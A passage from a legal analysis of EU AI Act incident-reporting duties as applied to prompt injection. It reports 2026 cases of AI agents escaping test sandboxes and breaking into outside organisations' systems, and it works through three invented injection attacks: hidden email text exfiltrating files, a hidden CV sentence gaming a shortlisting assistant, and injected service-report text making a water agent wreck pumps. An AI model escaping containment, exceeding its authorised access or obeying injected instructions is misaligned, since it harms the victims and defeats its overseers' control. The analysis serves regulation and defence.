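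Under the draft guidance, the rule leaves only fundamental-rights infringements reportable for AI systems in critical infrastructure, because the sectors in this part of Annex III, such as water, gas and electricity, are already subject to NIS2 and the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. Oddly, on this reading, nobody would have to report under Article 73 if a water company's AI system followed an injected instruction and permanently wrecked the main pumps, although the article has a special two-day deadline for such disruptions. The system's provider would still have to report it if the system delayed pipe repairs in areas where an ethnic minority lives.

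Article 73(9) doesn't require such a broad exception. Under the Article, the exception depends on whether the provider is subject to an equivalent duty, while under the draft it depends on the sector in which the system is used. A water company that builds its own system may well qualify under the Article, but a software firm that sells the system to the water company may have no comparable duty, and then it should have to report the wrecked pumps.

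Another part of the draft supports this narrower reading. It says that a disruption already reported under NIS2, whether by the provider or its customers, should also count as a serious incident under the AI Act if it is irreversible and an AI system caused it. This advice would have little purpose if systems for critical infrastructure were exempt. The better reading is therefore that the exception depends on the provider's own duties, but the final guidance should say so clearly.

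If the Commission keeps its broad reading, authorities would still learn of most major disruptions, and usually sooner, because NIS2 requires a first warning within 24 hours and also covers incidents that could have caused severe disruption. But the warning goes to a cybersecurity team or authority, which may not be the one that supervises AI systems. The exception doesn't affect Article 55. If the water company's system ran on a model with systemic risk, the model's developer might have to report the wrecked pumps to the AI Office, even though the system's provider would not have to report them to anyone under the Act.

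### Parallel duties under NIS2, GDPR and DORA

One attack can require reports under several laws. Besides NIS2, the draft guidance mentions the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers IT risks in finance.

| Law and who reports | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2: organisations in critical sectors | A significant incident, such as one that has caused or could cause severe disruption of services | National computer security incident response team or, where applicable, the competent authority | Early warning within 24 hours and notification within 72 hours of becoming aware; final report within one month after the notification |
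| GDPR: organisations that decide how personal data is used | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people's rights at risk | Data protection authority | Without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| DORA: banks, insurers and other financial firms | A major IT-related incident | The competent authority for the firm | First notice within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware; intermediate report within 72 hours of the first notice; final report within one month of the intermediate report |

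Suppose a bank builds its own system to assess loan applications, and a prompt injection hidden in one application makes the system send thousands of customers' files to an outsider. The bank may have to notify its financial supervisor within hours and the data protection authority within three days. If the leak is a large-scale infringement of data protection obligations, the bank must also report it under Article 73.

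The exception in Article 73(9) doesn't remove that third report, because providers must still report fundamental-rights infringements. The exception therefore does little to prevent double reporting of prompt injections that steal personal data, even though data breaches are among the incidents that companies most clearly have to report already. Makers of software products may have further deadlines under the Cyber Resilience Act.

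### The plan for a single reporting point

In November 2025, the Commission proposed a single online portal for incident reports as part of its wider Digital Omnibus, a separate bill from the Digital Omnibus on AI. ENISA would run the portal, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. A company would file its information in one place, and the portal would forward it to the authorities that need it. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* calls this principle "report once, share many".

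The proposal doesn't include reports under the AI Act. According to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting*, the proposal would cover NIS2, GDPR, DORA, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, the Cyber Resilience Act and eIDAS, the EU's law on electronic identification. The bank in the example could report the leak to its financial supervisor and the data protection authority through the portal, but would have to file its AI Act report separately.

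DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026) asks lawmakers to add the AI Act to the shared reporting portal. The industry association also wants a single reporting template and more consistent deadlines, because a portal alone wouldn't make the duties the same. For example, the proposal changes where organisations file NIS2 reports but not what triggers them, what they contain or when they are due, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*. Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package* expects harmonised templates and longer GDPR deadlines to save companies money.

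The bill to create the portal is not yet law. Germany, France, Italy and the Netherlands had agreed on a joint position by early 2026, according to Germany's comments in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII (Digital omnibus)* (2026). BILL's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* listed the bill in October as still under negotiation between the Parliament and the Council. Lawmakers could therefore still add the AI Act to the bill before companies must file their first reports under Article 73.

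## The 2026 incidents and the first use of enforcement powers

Providers of high-risk systems do not have to report anything under Article 73 until at least December 2027, but providers of models with systemic risk have already had to decide what to report. In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI later confirmed that its agents had also taken over a public wiki.

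None of these incidents was a prompt injection, because no attacker had planted instructions for the agents to follow. They matter for prompt injection because Article 55 imposes the same reporting duty whether or not an attacker was involved, and they were the first public test of how far that duty extends.

### What happened and who was told

Hugging Face, which runs a public platform for AI models and datasets, disclosed a significant breach on 16 July 2026. It said that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the entire attack. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the attack came from its own agents, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased OpenAI model. According to Bastians and Herbosch, OpenAI was testing the agents' cybersecurity skills internally when they escaped the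 test environment and broke into some of Hugging Face's systems.

The public therefore first heard about the attack from the victim. OpenAI later published a technical report and allowed an outside investigation, as Fischer and Presta describe. It also notified the AI Office sometime before the end of August.

Anthropic followed at the end of July, disclosing that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. It published its own report on the incident. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies also voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it isn't clear whether Anthropic's included a formal serious incident report.

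The third incident was stranger and did much less damage. In the spring, OpenAI agents filled a dormant German-language wiki with messages, using it as an improvised discussion forum. Hennis cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leadership knew about this for weeks before saying anything publicly. OpenAI confirmed the incident in early September and promised a framework for disclosing such events (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*). It published the framework on 16 September, along with further cases of agents taking unexpected actions.

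Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki to the AI Office. Hennis, writing for a training company on 8 September, says it did and that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier had confirmed this the day before. Ten days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face attack but not the wiki. Euractiv is more likely to be right. Both accounts go back to the same Commission warning, that incident reports are "not just a tick-box", but Euractiv had covered that warning itself and was still in direct contact with the Commission. Hennis may have taken remarks about the Hugging Face report to be about the wiki.

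Euractiv also found that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a fourth incident. Independent security researchers said OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it couldn't confirm the rest. The researchers, not OpenAI, had made the incident public, though the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company.

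Companies were also slow to disclose incidents elsewhere. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government, through a general public inbox, that an agent had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and only after a newspaper asked for comment.

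### Whether the Hugging Face breach was a serious incident

Breaking into a company's servers counts as a serious incident under the Act only if it leads to one of four listed harms. Fischer and Presta think the Hugging Face attack arguably led to none of them. Nobody was hurt, and no critical infrastructure failed.

The other two harms are harder to rule out. If the agents reached personal data, someone may have infringed data protection law, and the definition doesn't require such an infringement to be serious. However, Fischer and Presta note that most of the known attacks by escaped agents exposed no personal data. Cleaning up compromised servers costs money, but harm to property counts only if it is serious. A report would have been due if the facts supported either harm.

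The breach is easier to classify on the Commission's wider reading, under which a serious cybersecurity breach is reportable even if it causes none of the four harms. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, lists cyberattacks as an example of such a breach and allows five days for the initial report. OpenAI knew of its models' involvement by 21 July at the latest, when it announced it, so on this reading its report was due by 26 July.

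The Commission's guidelines fit the case less well than the Code does. They refer to breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure, but the servers belonged to Hugging Face. The Commission could reply that the agents first had to get past OpenAI's containment, which would make the escape a breach related to the model. Even then, the wider reading would have a weak legal basis.

Bastians and Herbosch nevertheless conclude that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the Act, but they warn that future incidents may not be. At least two features of the July breach could easily be absent from a future incident. The victim noticed the attack and announced it, which made it hard for OpenAI to stay silent. One of the two models was also already on the market, which may determine whether the Act applied to the test.

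### Whether the Act covers tests before release

Three provisions limit how far the Act applies to a developer's research. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model or system before it goes on the market or into service. Article 3(63), which defines general-purpose AI models, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

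Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, relies on these limits to argue that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes him in its summary of a Euronews report. He adds that lawmakers never envisaged agents escaping during tests, and that it is a stretch to say a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes.

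The Commission doesn't claim a general power over testing. "We won't enforce in the testing phase," an unnamed official told Euronews. But the official argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory.

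The comparison explains why a regulator would want this power, but not where the Act grants it. A company places a model on the market by supplying it to others commercially. An escaped agent may do damage in the EU without anyone there having received a product. "Impact on the EU market" is part of the Act's definition of systemic risk, which determines what a provider must assess once the Act applies, not whether it applies.

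The exclusion in Article 2(8) doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but that exception probably doesn't help the Commission. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. Typically, a company tries out a recruitment tool with a few real employers. An agent that leaves a simulation against its developer's wishes doesn't fit that definition well. Even if it did, an unreleased model would still fall outside the definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63), and Article 55 applies only to models within that definition.

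GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, was already on the market when it was tested in July, so the testing was not "prior to" its release and the exclusion in Article 3(63) no longer applied. OpenAI therefore owed all the duties in Article 55, including the duty to report serious incidents. The Act doesn't limit that duty to what customers do with a model, and recital 115 refers to incidents caused by a model's development as well as its use.

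The duty concerns the model, whatever software surrounds it, so OpenAI would have a weak argument if it claimed that the agents it tested were a separate, unreleased product that merely contained GPT-5.6 Sol. The involvement of a second, unreleased model that is outside the Act doesn't remove the duties that apply to GPT-5.6 Sol. An indirect causal link is enough under Article 3(49), so OpenAI could successfully blame the unreleased model for the damage only if the logs showed that GPT-5.6 Sol played almost no part in the attack.

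Using a released model brings the test within the Act, but OpenAI has to report the breach only if it meets the definition of a serious incident. If OpenAI had run the same test with the unreleased model alone, Scannell's objection would be much stronger. Anthropic's duty to report also depends partly on whether the Claude model in its tests was already on sale.

As a result, the reporting duty is weakest for a developer's newest models, which are often the most capable and the least well understood. A company could avoid the duty by keeping released models out of its riskiest tests, but not indefinitely, because once it releases the new model, it must assess and reduce the model's systemic risks. If it has signed the Code, it must also explain to the AI Office why it considers those risks acceptable, and it would be hard to leave an earlier escape out of that explanation.

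Two other provisions also suggest that lawmakers didn't intend to exempt everything before release. Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks once it knows that a model will cross the computing threshold for systemic risk, which can be before training has finished. Article 55 refers to systemic risks that may stem from a model's development. A court could use these provisions to narrow the exclusions, but it would have to overcome the plain wording of Article 3(63), so a reading that covers only released models is safer.

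The exclusion for scientific research in Article 2(6) makes little difference here because OpenAI and Anthropic build their models to sell. The exclusion is also narrower than many researchers assume. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics who publish their work on platforms such as GitHub or Hugging Face may come under the Act. The rules match the risks poorly if publication can bring a university's model under the Act while a company's unreleased model stays outside it even after hacking another firm.

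GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026, recommends that reporting laws expressly cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The gap also exists in California, where officials said that the Hugging Face breach didn't meet the state's mandatory reporting threshold either. GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents, which EU law doesn't require, and rules on which data developers must preserve.

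### Why a company might report more than it has to

OpenAI probably had no duty to report the wiki. Hennis (2026), in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, argues that the event fell below the Act's threshold, and a few agents chatting on a disused website seem unlikely to have caused any of the four harms. The Code's wider list doesn't clearly cover the event either, unless the takeover was a serious cybersecurity breach. Under the Code, the incident matters more as a warning sign for the company's own risk assessment. Hennis points out that the Code lists watching public forums for patterns of use as an optional monitoring method, and a wiki full of agents is such a pattern.

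A company in OpenAI's position could still have good reasons to file a report. Under the Code, a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing. OpenAI had also just said that it needed to disclose more, and Hennis notes that a narrow reading of the Act would look inconsistent with that promise. The threshold is so uncertain that a lawyer might advise reporting because an unnecessary report costs much less than a fine for failing to report.

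Companies also have incentives not to report. If an event was reportable, a late report shows the AI Office how late it is. The Code's longest deadline is 15 days after the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and OpenAI's leadership reportedly knew about the wiki for weeks. A report can also lead to more questions. The AI Office judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic provided voluntarily to be insufficient and demanded more. If Euractiv's account is correct, OpenAI decided against reporting the wiki.

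GovAI suggests piloting safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection in return for early and candid reports. This could also help with prompt injection, because a company that finds a successful injection in its logs faces a similar choice about how soon and how candidly to report it.

### What the Commission can do to a model provider

The Commission can use four main powers against providers of general-purpose AI models. The AI Office does most of the work.

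| Power | When it is available | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | When the Commission needs information to assess compliance | The provider must supply documents and answers by a set date |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk | The AI Office or experts it appoints test the model, if necessary with access to its source code |
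| Measures (Article 93) | When they are necessary and appropriate | The provider must comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Fine (Article 101) | When a provider has broken the rules intentionally or negligently | Up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission can fine a provider for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a request for information, even if the provider's models are safe. If a provider doesn't answer, the Commission can send a further request and then impose a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

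Evaluations matter because most of what the AI Office knows about a model comes from its provider. Testers could check a provider's claims about containment or try prompt injections that the provider hadn't. The scientific panel of independent experts, which advises the Commission, can prompt an evaluation by issuing an alert about a systemic risk. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses access to its model.

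The Commission can order specific measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. Article 93 doesn't expressly require an evaluation for the more drastic step of restricting or withdrawing a model, but that step must still be necessary and appropriate, which would be hard to show without solid evidence about the model. A provider can also offer commitments to reduce a risk. The Commission can make these binding and close the matter, which may appeal to both sides when the law is this unclear.

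The maximum fine is €15 million for companies with a turnover of up to €500 million, and 3% of turnover for larger ones. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million could in theory be fined €15 million, or 15% of its turnover, but the fine must be proportionate. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its response. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

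The Commission doesn't have to use these powers in sequence. If a company's answers showed a clear breach, the Commission could fine the company without first testing or restricting any model.

Timing is a bigger obstacle in the 2026 cases. The duties in Article 55 were already binding when the agents escaped, but the Commission can fine providers for breaking them only from 2 August 2026. EU law generally forbids retroactive penalties, so a fine for poor containment in July would face a strong objection. The Commission would have a stronger case for fining failures that continued after 2 August, such as a missing report or an insecure test environment.

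### From the first requests to possible proceedings

The Commission used its new powers for the first time in the last week of August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that it had sent requests to some developers of the most advanced models, but she didn't name them. Some providers didn't receive a request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 AI companies how they complied with EU copyright rules.

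The security questions followed the main parts of Article 55 and the Code. The Commission asked how companies protect their models and infrastructure, particularly how they stop people or AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what companies do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. Monitoring matters directly for prompt injection because a developer that doesn't monitor its agents in use will rarely learn that someone has hijacked them.

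In October, Virkkunen told a group of news agencies that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). In a speech on 14 October, she said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. Constantin reports that the security questions include whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

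It is not entirely clear whether the two companies received new requests in October or whether the public only then learned who had received the August ones. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, dates their requests to October, but the three topics Virkkunen listed that month closely match those from August, so much of the October coverage probably concerned requests the Commission had already sent. On 14 October, Euronews (2026), in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, called the two companies' cases the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules and asked whether the Act covers models that escape from tests.

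The scientific panel had met Virkkunen in the week before that report. According to Bot Mutiny, the panel's experts warned that leading developers were investing in ever more powerful models while their security and safety practices were inadequate, and that many incidents might be going unreported. They also said that more capable models tend to drift further from their design objectives. These warnings support wider reporting duties, but they don't establish whether any particular incident was reportable.

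In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The question about effects in the EU suggests that the Commission was gathering evidence for its argument that an escape falls under its authority once it affects the EU market.

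Some campaigners want the Commission to go much further. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers called on EU leaders to support full enforcement, from evaluations to fines and the removal of models from the market. They also argued that the EU needs its own capacity to check developers' claims, because the most demanding duties rest largely on companies' own declarations. The wiki and RubyGems incidents lend that argument some support, since the AI Office can't assess incidents it doesn't know about.

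On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies. According to Stanciuc, the proceedings could open as early as that month, but the decision could slip to January. As of 6 December, the Commission had confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would not mean that either company had broken the law.

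The people who spoke to Bloomberg said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A case on that basis would avoid the dispute over what a serious incident is, because the duty to assess systemic risks applies whether or not any of the four harms has occurred. The Commission would still have to show that the risk was systemic and, for any model not yet on the market, that the Act applied to it. GPT-5.6 Sol would therefore be the easier model to bring a case over, even if the unreleased model did more of the hacking.

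## Prompt injection assessed under the duties in three worked cases

Researchers have published many attacks on AI agents, but documented attacks in real operations are still fairly rare. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) cites studies showing that attackers mostly prefer cheaper, more reliable methods, such as phishing and stolen passwords. The three cases below are invented.

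All three cases are set in March 2029, on the assumption that each system came on the market after the rules for high-risk systems started to apply, and that the law and the draft guidance haven't changed since December 2026. Each system runs on a model with systemic risk, whose developer has signed the Code of Practice. Each day in a deadline is 24 hours, counted from the moment of awareness. This is cautious because the EU's general rules on time limits can allow more time, by leaving out the first day of a limit set in days and moving a weekend deadline to the next working day.

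### Whether a successful injection is an "incident"

A company whose system obeyed an injected instruction would struggle to argue that nothing malfunctioned, even though language models are supposed to follow instructions. In its draft guidance on Article 73, the European Commission describes a malfunction as a function that doesn't perform as intended, or a system that falls short of the performance stated in its technical documentation. An assistant that obeys a stranger's instructions isn't performing as its provider intended.

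Article 3(49) covers incidents as well as malfunctions, and the Commission's examples include misclassifications and "unexpected system behaviour". A successful attack is therefore an incident in all three cases below, even if the provider's documentation states that about one attack in 1,000 succeeds. A provider might claim that such an attack is within the stated performance, but that would not change this classification. It is harder to determine whether the incident led to one of the four listed harms.

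Prompt injection often fits that list badly. Pustozerova and colleagues explain that traditional security reporting assumes an attacker exploits a system and harms the organisation that runs it, while safety reporting aims to protect other people from the AI. Article 3(49) mostly covers harm to people, infrastructure and the environment.

### Case one: an office assistant sends out confidential files

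An engineering company buys an office assistant from a software firm. The assistant is a desktop app that can search the company's files and send email. It uses a hosted model from a separate developer.

On Monday 5 March, a stranger sends the company an email with hidden text. When an employee asks for a summary of the day's mail, the assistant follows the hidden text and sends an outside address 40 files about a coming tender and a spreadsheet of 300 employees' salaries and sick leave. A manager notices at 9 a.m. on Tuesday. By noon, the software firm has found the injected text in its logs, and at 3 p.m. it tells the model's developer.

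**Duties before the attack.** *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. This assistant isn't high-risk, so the software firm has no duties under Articles 9, 15, 20 or 73. Article 55 required the developer to test the model for injection only if injection could contribute to a systemic risk. The Cyber Resilience Act covers the app because customers install it.

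Suppose the developer tested the model in a realistic mock office, using attacks that adapted to the model's defences. It found that 0.5% of attempts succeeded, and it advised its customers to restrict where an assistant can send files. It also considered what would happen if attackers targeted many companies at once, and judged the remaining risk acceptable. The developer has probably met its duties under Article 55.

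The software firm ignored the advice and let the assistant send any file to any address without asking for approval. This doesn't break the AI Act, but it probably breaks the Cyber Resilience Act, because the firm could have prevented it with a small amount of ordinary code.

Nobody was hurt and no infrastructure failed. The engineering company still has its files and can use them, so the theft wouldn't be serious harm to property under the Commission's draft. The company may lose the tender, but Article 3(49) doesn't list lost business among the harms.

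The remaining possibility is an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights. The prices and drawings are irrelevant to this, but the spreadsheet contains personal data, some of it about health. If the engineering company gave the assistant access to sick-leave records for no good reason, it may have infringed data protection law. If it had limited the assistant's access sensibly, there may be no infringement and therefore no serious incident. The developer can hardly determine within a few days whether the company infringed the law.

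The developer could also argue that the incident didn't *lead to* an infringement, because the poor access control came first. A court would probably reject this argument, since it would exclude most data breaches from the definition.

The number of people affected may matter too. In its draft guidance, the Commission wants providers to report only large-scale infringements under Article 73, and 300 employees of one company would probably be too few. But the guidance expressly excludes reports under Article 55, so the developer can't safely rely on that limit.

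The developer must also consider whether the theft falls into the Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches. Theft from one medium-sized company is probably not serious enough, but neither the Code nor the Commission's guidelines set a threshold. If the same email had reached 100,000 assistants and worked on 0.5% of them, 500 companies would have lost files. If each company had 300 employees, the leak would have affected 150,000 people, and the developer would be wise to report it.

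**Who reports, and by when.** The latest times for each report are:

| Report | From | To | Latest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning under the Cyber Resilience Act | Software firm | ENISA's platform | Wednesday 7 March, noon |
| Data breach notice under the GDPR | Engineering company | Data protection authority | Friday 9 March, 9 a.m. |
| Fuller notification under the Cyber Resilience Act | Software firm | ENISA's platform | Friday 9 March, noon |
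| Article 55, if this is a serious cybersecurity breach | Model developer | AI Office | Sunday 11 March, 3 p.m. |
| Article 55, if this is only an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | Model developer | AI Office | Wednesday 21 March, 3 p.m. |

The software firm must report because an attacker has exploited a vulnerability in its product. This is the main legal difference from EchoLeak, where Microsoft knew of no exploitation against customers. Although the theft is a typical prompt injection attack, only two of the reports in the table come from the AI Act, and they are the least certain.

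### Case two: hidden text in CVs

A small firm sells employers a browser-based recruitment assistant that uses a model licensed from another company. Over three months, 200 employers in four EU countries use the assistant to shortlist 4,000 of 40,000 applicants. A hidden sentence that manipulates the assistant's shortlisting has spread online, and 800 of the applicants put it in their CVs. It gets them shortlisted nine times out of ten.

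If these 800 people are as well qualified as everyone else, about 80 of them would have made the shortlist on merit. With the sentence, about 728 make it, 720 because the sentence works and eight of the other 80 on merit. The extra 648 take places that would have gone to honest applicants.

**Duties before the attack.** The assistant is high-risk, so the firm had to manage its risks, secure it and monitor it after the sale. Before release, the firm tried 50 known injections, and the assistant resisted them all. But its software passed the model text that was invisible to human readers. Ordinary code could have removed that text, so the firm would struggle to show that it had reduced the risk as far as technically feasible.

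Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), gives similar advice in a non-binding guide to cybersecurity under Article 15. Its example is a system that decides on applications for public aid. The applicants supply the data, and one of them might obtain aid by entering a malicious pattern. The provider in the example therefore checks incoming data for suspicious values, and a separate team attacks the system again each time the developers change the model.

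AESIA also recommends keeping a history of inputs when an attacker can control them, so that the system can raise an alarm when several are extremely similar. Whole CVs differ too much for a simple comparison to raise that alarm, but a check for repeated passages would probably have found the hidden sentence long before 800 CVs contained it.

Paragraph 14 of the Commission's draft excludes incidents caused by "wrong, unexpected use" by system-users. The firm could invoke this exclusion by claiming that an applicant who uploads a CV is a user. The Act doesn't define "user", and the claim would be stronger if applicants chatted with the assistant themselves.

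Even then, the exclusion would apply only if the use were unexpected. Article 15 requires the firm to protect the system against people who try to alter its outputs, so the firm has to expect them. If the exclusion covered attacks, providers would never have to report successful ones, even though they must defend their systems against them.

The exclusion applies more clearly if an employer causes the problem, for instance by ignoring the firm's instructions and switching off a filter for hidden text. But if the filter also blocks many honest CVs, the firm should foresee that some employers will switch it off.

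Losing a place to someone who cheated is unfair, but that alone isn't discrimination. EU equality law forbids employers from disadvantaging people on grounds such as sex, ethnicity, religion, disability or age, and the hidden sentence favours whoever uses it. The Commission's example of a reportable infringement of fundamental rights is different, because it involves a recruitment system that excludes people for their gender or ethnicity.

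The firm's breach of Article 15 probably doesn't count as the infringement, even though the AI Act is partly meant to protect fundamental rights. The definition requires the incident to lead to the infringement, and here the firm broke Article 15 before anyone cheated. If the breach did count, almost any failure of a high-risk system could be a serious incident, and the other three harms in the definition would hardly matter.

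The answer could change if one group used the trick more than others. Suppose half of the 40,000 applicants are women, but the sentence spread on a forum for programmers and 80% of those who used it are men. The shortlist would then contain about 1,802 women and 2,198 men, instead of 2,000 of each. A woman's chance of being shortlisted would fall from 10% to 9%, and a man's would rise to 11%.

EU law also forbids indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage without an objective justification. Nothing justifies ranking people by hidden text, so the dispute would be about whether a gap of two percentage points is large enough to be a particular disadvantage. If a court found that it is, as it could, the infringement might also meet the Commission's test of scale, with 20,000 women affected in four countries.

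On the original facts, the firm probably doesn't have a serious incident to report. If the pattern disadvantages women, it may well have one.

**Who reports, and by when**

A researcher tells the firm about the sentence at 2 p.m. on Thursday 8 March. The firm searches its stored CVs, and at 4 p.m. on Friday 16 March its analysis shows that women have disproportionately lost places.

The firm has a good argument that it wasn't aware of a possible serious incident until the Friday. Under the normal 15-day limit, it would have until Saturday 31 March at 4 p.m. to report. But the same practice occurred in four countries at once, so this may be a widespread infringement. The firm would then have only two days, until Sunday 18 March at 4 p.m. It would send the report to the market surveillance authority in each country where the harm occurred. It wouldn't report to the AI Office, because another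 company supplies the model.

Article 20 may require action sooner. Because the attack works so often, the firm must correct its product immediately after the researcher's report on 8 March. It may also have to inform the authorities then, without waiting for the analysis.

The model's developer would have to report only if it learned of an infringement involving its model, and it would then have 15 days to do so. The draft guidance's large-scale requirement doesn't formally apply to the developer, so in theory the developer might have to report an infringement that the firm would not have to report.

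### Case three: an agent causes a water outage

A water company uses an agent that monitors water pressure and can start or stop pumps to protect the pipes. A software firm sells the agent, which runs on the water company's servers and sends requests to another developer's model. The agent also reads service reports from contractors.

At 2 a.m. on Saturday 10 March, hidden text in one of these reports makes the agent close a valve and run the two main pumps dry. The pumps burn out, and 80,000 people lose their water supply. The water company notices at once and traces the command to the agent at 8 a.m. It calls the software firm at 9 a.m. The firm finds the injected text at 3 p.m. and tells the model's developer at 5 p.m.

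**Duties before the attack.** In critical infrastructure, an AI system is high-risk only if it is meant to be a safety component. Recital 55 of the Act gives systems that monitor water pressure as an example, so this agent qualifies. An agent that only sends out repair crews might not. However, the Commission may take a broader view, because its draft includes a system that ranks pipe-replacement projects among the reportable examples.

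The firm tested how often an injection could fool the agent, but it let the agent override the pumps' normal limits. It could have used a simple cut-off, outside the agent's control, to stop any pump that was running dry. Without one, the firm probably hasn't met Articles 9 and 15.

The developer had more reason to test for this attack than for the theft in case one, because the Code requires signatories to consider risks to critical infrastructure. If the developer tested agents with access to industrial controls, reduced the risk and warned its customers about the remaining risk, it has a good case that it met Article 55.

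**Was the outage serious and irreversible?** The Commission's factors for a serious disruption include an imminent threat to life or physical safety, the destruction of key infrastructure, and disruption to social and economic activities. An outage for 80,000 people, with both main pumps destroyed, would very likely count as serious.

Whether the disruption is irreversible depends on what happened to the equipment. It clearly wouldn't be if the pumps had only tripped a fuse and supply had returned by 11 a.m. Under the Commission's draft guidance, a disruption is more likely to be irreversible if it destroys specialised equipment that isn't readily available. Suppose the water company restores supply after four days with borrowed pumps, but the manufacturer needs 14 months to build replacements. The guidance then favours a report within two days. In ordinary language, though, the disruption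 is over once people have water again, and a court could disagree with the guidance.

But nobody can use the pumps any more, so their loss is probably serious harm to property whether or not the disruption is irreversible. On these facts, irreversibility mainly determines whether the firm has two days or 15 to report. The outage could also cause serious harm to health. Pipes that lose pressure can draw in dirty water, and under the draft a single illness that requires a hospital stay can be enough.

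**The exception for operators that report under other laws.** As worded, the exception in Article 73(9) depends on the provider's own reporting duties. On the better reading, the software firm must therefore report the outage even though its customer reports under NIS2. On the broad reading in the draft guidance, the firm wouldn't have to report it.

In a guide to serious incidents, AESIA (2025) also describes the exception in terms of the provider, not the sector, though it doesn't discuss this dispute. Even a water company that had built its own agent couldn't be certain that the exception applied, because the Act doesn't define when a reporting duty is "equivalent".

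**Who reports, and by when.** The latest times are close together:

| Report | From | To | Latest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning under NIS2 | Water company | National incident response team or authority | Sunday 11 March, 2 a.m. |
| Deployer's notice under the AI Act | Water company | Software firm, then the market surveillance authority | Sunday 11 March, 8 a.m. |
| Early warning under the Cyber Resilience Act | Software firm | ENISA's platform | Sunday 11 March, 3 p.m. |
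| Article 73, if the disruption is irreversible | Software firm | Market surveillance authority | Monday 12 March, 9 a.m. |
| Article 55, if the disruption is irreversible | Model developer | AI Office | Monday 12 March, 5 p.m. |
| Article 73, if only the pumps count | Software firm | Market surveillance authority | Sunday 25 March, 9 a.m. |

The firm should send an incomplete report by Monday morning even if it doesn't yet know how long the new pumps will take. It will also want to change the agent's software that weekend, but it should first save the version that failed and tell the authority.

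### What regulators and scholars have said about injection

The European Commission's preliminary views on AI agents don't answer the questions about reporting in these cases.

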